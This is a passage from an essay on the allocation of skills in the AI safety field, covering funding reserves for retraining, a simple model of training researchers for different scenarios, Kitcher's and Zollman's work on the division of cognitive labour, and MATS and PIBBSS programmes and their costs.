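All these figures apply only if donors still want to pay. They may not if the predicted dates pass and discredit the field, as Toby Ord fears. Researchers who go into policy might be hurt most, because their work depends on officials trusting their judgement.

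Nobody has measured how large this effect would be. MIRI's experience is only a partial guide, because it changed direction while public interest in AI risk was growing. Even so, MIRI did not know how many of the funders of its research in 2019 would pay for policy work. It could tolerate that uncertainty because it had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, thanks to large donations in 2020 and 2021 and a good year on the stock market.

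Few small non-profits have that much in reserve, and a fellow on a six-month grant has almost nothing. Donors could set money aside for retraining while they still have confidence in the field. Reserving three months' stipend for each new fellow would add $15,000 to the roughly $30,000 that MATS budgets per fellow for stipend and computing over ten weeks.

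## What is a more varied skill base worth?

A field can prepare for a change of scenario by setting money aside for retraining. It can also train some people for other scenarios in advance, so that fewer have to start again later, but those people contribute less to work on the scenario most of their colleagues expect.

### Keeping a choice open

Because of option value, a small investment can be worthwhile when a large one is not. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a new kind of AI will make theory essential. A full theory programme would take 5 units of work away from near-term research. It would produce 10 units of useful work if the new AI arrives and nothing otherwise. Its expected return is 4 units, which is less than the 5 given up, so the field should not start it now.

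But suppose that 2 of the 5 units would pay for a small group of theorists, and that the field can wait to spend the other 3 until it knows whether it needs the full programme. The expected gain is then 0.4 × (10 − 3) − 2 = 0.8 units, so the small group is worth having even though the full programme is not. This holds only if the group can grow quickly enough once the field knows it is needed, and if the field could not build one from nothing just as fast.

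A field can have varied skills even if everyone in it is a specialist, so researchers don't each need to learn a bit of everything. Someone who divides her training equally between theory and experiments may never get good enough at either to do original work, and two people who each learn one will usually achieve more. But if a thousand people all specialise in experiments, they run out of good experiments and good mentors, and the thousandth adds less than the hundredth did.

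A specialist takes a larger risk than the field does. If her scenario never happens, she may lose much of the value of her training, while the field loses one bet among many. Too few people will therefore choose the less likely scenarios unless someone offers them good pay or long contracts.

### A model with 1,000 researchers

A simple model shows how large the benefit of variety could be. None of its inputs is a measurement. A field trains n of its 1,000 researchers for scenario A, in which experiments on language models are the most useful work, and the rest for scenario B, in which something else is. A happens with probability p. A researcher who trained for the wrong scenario is worth a fraction t of one who trained for the right one, where t is the transfer fraction. The value of the field's work grows with the square root of its effective size, so four times as many researchers achieve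 twice as much. The expected value is then

V = p·√(n + t(1000 − n)) + (1 − p)·√((1000 − n) + t·n)

The chance p that the field will mostly need A's skills can be much higher than the chance of short timelines, because experiments on language models would still be useful in many futures where transformative AI comes late.

To find the best mix, let a and b be the numbers under the two square roots. They are the field's effective sizes in the two scenarios, and they add up to 1000(1 + t). Training one person for B instead of A moves 1 − t from a to b. The mix is best when this no longer changes V, which happens when p/√a = (1 − p)/√b, or equivalently a/b = (p/(1 − p))².

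With p = 0.6 and t = 0.3, a/b is 2.25 and a + b is 1,300, so a is 900 and b is 400. Solving n + 0.3(1000 − n) = 900 gives n = 857. The value of this mix is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26.0. If everyone trains for A, a is 1,000 and b is 300, and the value is 0.6 × 31.62 + 0.4 × 17.32 = 25.9. The best mix is only 0.4% better than no variety.

| Chance of A (p) | Transfer fraction (t) | Best number to train for A | Value of best mix | Value if all train for A | Gain |
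|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 692 | 22.80 | 18.97 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 735 | 23.92 | 22.97 | 4% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 857 | 26.00 | 25.90 | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 27.92 | 27.92 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 500 | 25.50 | 24.47 | 4% |

The gain disappears once t reaches ((1 − p)/p)², which is 0.44 when p is 0.6. Above that value, people trained for A are good enough at B that the field does best by training everyone for the more likely scenario.

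At t = 0.1, the best mix makes the field 13% less effective if A happens and 84% more effective if B does. Training only 100 people for B, instead of the ideal 265, would still bring about two thirds of the possible improvement, raising V from 22.97 to 23.61.

Leverage, the extra good that work does in one scenario, has the same effect as a higher probability. If work does L times as much good in A as in B, the two terms of V have weights pL and 1 − p. Dividing both by their sum does not change which mix is best, so the field should act as if the chance of A were

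pL/(pL + 1 − p)

A 43% chance of A with double leverage is therefore equivalent to a 60% chance with equal leverage (0.86/1.43). With triple leverage, the factor tlevin used for the years before 2029, a 50% chance is equivalent to 75%, and full concentration is best for any t above 0.11. If work instead did one and a half times as much good in B as in A, a 60% chance of A would be equivalent to 50%.

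These results also depend on the square root. If V grew with effective size to the power 0.75, so that returns diminished more slowly, the 20% gain at t = 0 would shrink to about 5%, and full concentration would be best above t = 0.2.

Treating everything except A as a single scenario also overstates the value of variety. Suppose the other 40% consists of four scenarios with a 10% chance each, and no skills transfer between any of the five. The best mix is 900 people for A and 25 for each of the others, worth 0.6 × 30 + 4 × 0.1 × 5 = 20.0, which is only 5% better than training everyone for A. If as little as 3% of a specialist's effectiveness transfers between scenarios, training everyone for A is best. Not knowing which alternative will matter is therefore a better reason to teach skills that are useful in many scenarios than to train a few people for each.

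### How much would transfer in the time available?

The transfer fraction depends on how much time is left. A researcher who needs r years to retrain and is then s times as useful as an established specialist has a transfer fraction of t = s(T − r)/T, where T is the number of years left to finish the work. For an experimenter who needs six months to become half as useful as an experienced policy official, t is 0.25 with one year left and 0.45 with five.

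The table applies this formula to some changes the field might face. The inputs are guesses, and p is 0.6 in every row so that the rows can be compared.

| Change, and what experimenters must do | Years to retrain (r) | Usefulness afterwards (s) | Years left (T) | Transfer fraction (t) | Gain from best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines lengthen; run slower experiments on language models | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | none |
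| New kind of AI; learn to test it | 0.5 | 0.7 | 5 | 0.63 | none |
| New kind of AI; learn theory | 2.5 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.45 | none |
| New kind of AI; learn theory | 2.5 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.10 | 4% |
| Sudden threat of a coup; learn policy work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| Sudden threat of a pandemic; become virologists | over 2 | any | 2 | 0 | 20% |

If timelines only lengthen, there is hardly any reason to have trained people differently. Variety is valuable when the new work takes years to learn and the field has only a few years' notice. For example, an experimenter could retrain in theory in ten years but not in three, so the value of having trained theorists in advance depends on how much notice the field gets.

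The field could recruit existing virologists, so the last row is not a reason to train 308 of them. The field does have to train its own AI alignment theorists, because no other profession supplies them.

Automation is harder to fit into the model, because it would change scenario A as well. If AI agents run most experiments, each additional experimenter will add less than before, which favours variety. But agents could also help people do work they have not trained for, which would raise t and favour concentration.

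### Would researchers spread out on their own?

If neglected work were valuable enough, some researchers might take it up without anyone planning it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher worked out when this would happen. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study it with X-rays or guess its structure by building models, and everyone agrees that X-rays give each chemist a better chance. So they all choose X-rays, and nobody finds the structure if that method fails.

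In one version, a method's chance of success with n chemists is P(1 − e^(−kn)), where P is the limit the chance approaches as chemists are added and k measures how quickly it approaches that limit. Kitcher assumed that at most one of the two methods can succeed. If N chemists are available, the best number to assign to the first method is (kN + ln P₁ − ln P₂)/2k, where P₁ and P₂ are the values of P for the first and second methods.

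Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, and the limits are 60% for X-rays and 30% for models. The formula assigns 57 chemists to X-rays and 43 to models, which gives the community an 83% chance of success, compared with 60% if all 100 use X-rays.

Kitcher found, surprisingly, that selfish chemists can do better than high-minded ones. If they want only a prize, and everyone who used the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, a chemist will leave a crowded method for a less promising one with fewer rivals. With the same figures, the chemists settle at 72 on X-rays and 28 on models, and the community's chance of success is 81%, almost as high as under the best division.

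In this example, ambitious people spread out because crowding reduces each person's reward. In AI safety, crowding may instead increase the rewards for newcomers, since jobs, mentors and useful references are most plentiful where most people already work. Growing competition for places pushes some people out as a specialty fills up, but they may leave the field instead of turning to theory.

In Kitcher's second version, a method makes little progress until it has a critical mass of workers. If x is the share of the necessary workforce in place, the method reaches 3x² − 2x³ of its full potential. The first 20 people in a subject that needs 200 would achieve about 3% of its potential, compared with 32% if returns followed the square root of x. A small minority of theorists would then be poor insurance, and the field would have to choose between funding a large enough group and having none.

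Large communities are also likely to get stuck when a neglected method needs a critical mass of researchers, because one person who moves to it alone achieves too little to make the move worthwhile. Kitcher's remedy was for the head of a laboratory to move and take the graduate students along. A donor to AI safety could do something similar by funding ten theory positions at once, instead of waiting for ten people to move separately.

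In Kitcher's example, the chemists know the chances of success, which he admitted was an idealisation. AI safety researchers disagree by large factors about the chances of success in their own field. But his argument only requires that people can tell roughly when a method has too many or too few workers.

The economist Daron Acemoglu models a similar shortage of variety in commercial research in *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011). In his model, companies neglect technologies that will become profitable only later, because someone else is likely to improve on an early invention before its inventor can sell it. A planner who cared about long-run growth would choose a more diverse set of projects. Researchers with different interests or abilities partly correct the problem, because some of them work on neglected technologies even when other work would be more profitable.

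Safety researchers face a similar incentive if their next job depends on results they can show within months. But the field differs from a market because a few donors pay for much of it, and they can already act as Acemoglu's planner does. Some of these donors have looked at the alternatives and still prefer empirical work, which might be a mistake but is not the market failure he described.

### What dissenters and mentors add

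In the model of 1,000 researchers, everybody will know when the scenario has changed. In practice somebody has to notice, and people who never believed in the main scenario may notice first. Someone who studies how systems could keep learning after release will probably recognise a serious rival to language models earlier than someone who evaluates language models full-time.

Early warning could be worth more than the extra specialists. In the table above, an experimenter with three years left to learn and use theory has a transfer fraction of 0.10. If a warning gives her four years, the fraction rises to 0.6 × 1.5/4 = 0.23. Even if everyone trained for A, that increase would raise V by about 9%, more than twice the gain from the best mix at t = 0.1.

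However, specialists can raise false alarms. Someone who has spent ten years on a threat has reason to see signs of it everywhere, and a field that retrained its researchers after each warning would get little done. Specialists who dissent are most useful if other people understand their work well enough to check it.

The dissenters Kitcher valued most held on to ideas that most experts had good reason to reject. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force was strong enough to move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thought geology was better off for having them, even if each of them was unreasonable. He said the same about Joseph Priestley, who defended the phlogiston theory of burning long after most chemists had given it up. Priestley was wrong, so dissenters can be useful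 without being right, because they make sure that a rejected idea gets a proper test.

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Kevin Zollman (2009) studied how long such disagreement should last. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) describes his simulations and tests them further. Simulated researchers choose between two methods, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the other 50.1%. Each researcher uses the method she currently thinks is better, then updates her belief based on her own results and those of her contacts. If a run of bad luck convinces everyone that the better method is worse, they all stop using it and get no new evidence that could correct them.

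Zollman found that a group with fewer connections took longer to agree but was more likely to agree on the better method, because unlucky results in one part of the group did not change everyone's mind. Stubbornness had a similar benefit, but when researchers were both stubborn and poorly informed, the group never agreed. The ideal was therefore disagreement that lasted long enough for the group to test the alternatives but ended in time to act on the answer.

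Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with other settings and found that this result depends heavily on them. When the better method succeeded 51% of the time, fewer connections improved the group's chance of being right by only about two percentage points, and at 53% or more, there was no benefit. The benefit was substantial only when there were few researchers, little data and a small difference between the methods. Real communities rarely know whether they meet these conditions, so Rosenstock and colleagues advise against cutting communication. They still accept that temporary diversity helps, because this holds across many models.

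Zollman's historical example, the cause of stomach ulcers, is also in doubt. Doctors blamed acid for decades before Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium was the main cause. In the usual account, scientists gave up the bacterial theory after 1954, when the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. His method was unsuitable for detecting the bacterium responsible.

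*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) analysed the English-language literature from the ten years before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory. Earlier investigators had blamed the wrong microbes, others could not reproduce their results, and operations that reduced acid seemed to work. The case therefore doesn't show that one widely read study misled a whole field, but it may still show the harm of having too few people working on an unpopular theory, which is closer to what worries critics of AI safety training.

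None of this research is about training programmes. The simulated researchers can change method instantly, whereas an experimenter might need years to become a theorist. That strengthens the case for keeping some people in each line of work, because a field cannot quickly take up a subject that none of its members have studied. Variety of skill is also different from variety of opinion. A programme that taught ten techniques to people who all had the same view of the danger would gain little of the benefit that Zollman found. MATS seems to have some of this problem, since it is most likely to admit applicants whose ranking of AI risks is closest to its reference order.

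Dissenters can also help in the scenario they do not believe in. Weisberg and Muldoon simulated scientists searching for good approaches to a topic in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). They found that "mavericks", who avoid approaches others have already tried, made "followers" more productive, and that a mixture of the two was ideal in many areas of research. If this is true of AI safety, the 1,000-researcher model overstates what the field loses in scenario A by training people for B.

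Finally, the model leaves out the fact that specialists train their successors. If a field has 20 theorists and each trains one more every three years, it will have 80 after six years, provided the new ones also teach. If it starts with none, its first students will have to teach themselves or find help in university mathematics departments. This is the main reason to keep a minority of specialists even when their immediate benefit in the model is almost zero.

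### Fellowships for people from other disciplines

Donors can add variety by funding a separate programme instead of asking an existing one to change. In 2024, for example, Ryan Kidd of MATS gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, the fellowship for experienced researchers from other sciences. PIBBSS supported speculative basic research that MATS and the AI companies neglected. Kidd wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024) that he considered MATS's mix of research the better overall strategy, but MATS and the AI companies already covered that mix.

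Kidd thought such research might be critical if early AI systems failed to help with alignment, if AI became powerful more abruptly than he expected, or if AGI arrived later than he expected, all of which he considered less likely. In the model, too, the best use of the next grant depends on what everyone else is already doing, so someone can think PIBBSS's approach is worse for the field as a whole and still want more of it.

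His other main reason concerned Connectors, who link theory to experiment. Kidd thought they ideally need 12 to 24 months to develop, while MATS lasted ten weeks with an optional four-month extension. MATS also chose fellows to suit its mentors, not for their own research ideas. There were few jobs for Connectors, but those who succeeded tended to build teams and organisations around their ideas.

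Kidd mainly worried that PIBBSS was drifting towards mainstream interpretability, which would make it less useful for developing strange ideas. Nora Ammann, who had co-founded PIBBSS and led it until that June, replied that she had not been entirely happy with its first two years of research, because many intriguing theories had come to nothing without experiments to guide them. She wanted theory informed by experiments, with about 10% to 15% of fellows doing empirical machine learning, and would start to worry if more than 20% did.

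An interpretability researcher who had mentored at PIBBSS gave another reason for separate programmes. A fellowship that admits only the top 10% of applicants on measures of competence is less likely to get those with the most unusual backgrounds. PIBBSS could take people MATS would turn down and might get fresh ideas from them, even in a popular subject like interpretability.

Kidd named three successes, including Adam Shai's use of computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of prediction, to study what happens inside AI models. Shai is now a mentor at MATS, which lists his stream under both theory and empirical research. An idea that needed support from outside the mainstream has become an ordinary option for fellows, which is how a small investment in variety should work when it succeeds. But Ammann noted that Shai's ideas were already fairly mature when PIBBSS took them on, and we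 can't infer the usual result from three successes chosen by a donor.

### Longer posts and the Bridge track

MATS has since created a Residency that lasts about as long as Kidd thought Connectors need. It gives experienced researchers 6 to 24 months to pursue their own agendas, and the first residents start in early 2027. According to MATS's *One program, three ways to contribute*, the Bridge track is for people in fields such as physics, mathematics, neuroscience and law. Those new to AI safety have a week of orientation, then spend three weeks reworking a piece of their earlier research around a threat relevant to safety. An established academic can use a sabbatical of up to two years to try the field without giving up her career.

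The Bridge track imports specialists instead of training them, so it can supply expertise for which the model's t is close to zero, such as virology or constitutional law.

Whether the track produces much variety will depend on whom MATS admits. It is also open to MATS alumni who are waiting for a place at a leading AI company, and they would mostly bring skills the field already has. A newcomer who has three weeks to fit her work to a recognised threat may choose one that everybody already accepts. The Residency's reviews come every 12 weeks, and MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard* says they look for reviewable evidence and demonstrated progress. A theorist who spent those weeks on a failed proof may struggle to provide either.

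Cost is another limit. MATS pays Residents $155,000 to $285,000 a year and plans to accept up to 30 a year. If all 30 stayed for a full year, their pay alone would total $4.65 million to $8.55 million. For its winter 2027 fellowship, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, plus a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks and $8,000 on the others. A year's pay for one Resident would cover the stipends and full computing budgets of two to four technical fellows for three months.

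That comparison favours the Residency if the Resident has a skill the field lacks and the alternative is a few more experimenters in a field that already has many. But if short-timeline work is as urgent as Ryan Greenblatt believes, it favours the fellows, because they can start at once, while the Resident may spend a year finding her direction.

### Tracks, doctorates and lessons in strategy

Separate tracks for theory and policy are a cheaper way to make the skill base more varied. A policy fellow at MATS costs the same as an experimenter or up to $8,000 a month less, because the computing budget is smaller. The field loses the work of whoever would otherwise have had the place. For theory, that loss may be small at first, since many people on MATS's last waiting list had selected the theory track, and some of them would presumably make better theorists than experimenters. But more places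 would require more mentors, and a ten-week track can only introduce people to theory.

Doctoral funding would produce the mentors, but slowly. At MATS's stipend rate, supporting one student for five years would cost $384,000, as much as the stipends for 20 three-month fellowships. Universities often pay part of this, and the degree is useful outside AI safety. Doctoral funding makes the most sense for mathematically gifted people at the start of their careers, who have the least to contribute in the next two years.

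Programmes could also teach strategy alongside experiments, so that fellows learn about other threat models and what would be evidence against their own. MATS now has a separate track for strategy and forecasting. One of its mentors is Oliver Habryka, who complained in 2025 that many fellows could not explain why AI might be an existential risk. But a separate track does little for the fellows who run experiments, who most need to notice if their work has stopped being useful.

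Teaching everyone some strategy would add few new specialists, but it might raise the transfer fraction. In the model, with p = 0.6 and everybody trained for A, raising t from 0.1 to 0.2 increases V by 7%, compared with 4% from the best mix at t = 0.1. The field would still gain if the broader training made every researcher up to 13% less effective. One day a week for strategy would take up a fifth of a ten-week fellowship but only a tiny part of a career.

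Nobody has shown that such lessons would raise t by nearly that much. They might help people recognise when to move without preparing them any better for the new work. A programme could find out by giving former fellows a short project outside their specialty and comparing those who had the lessons with those who did not.
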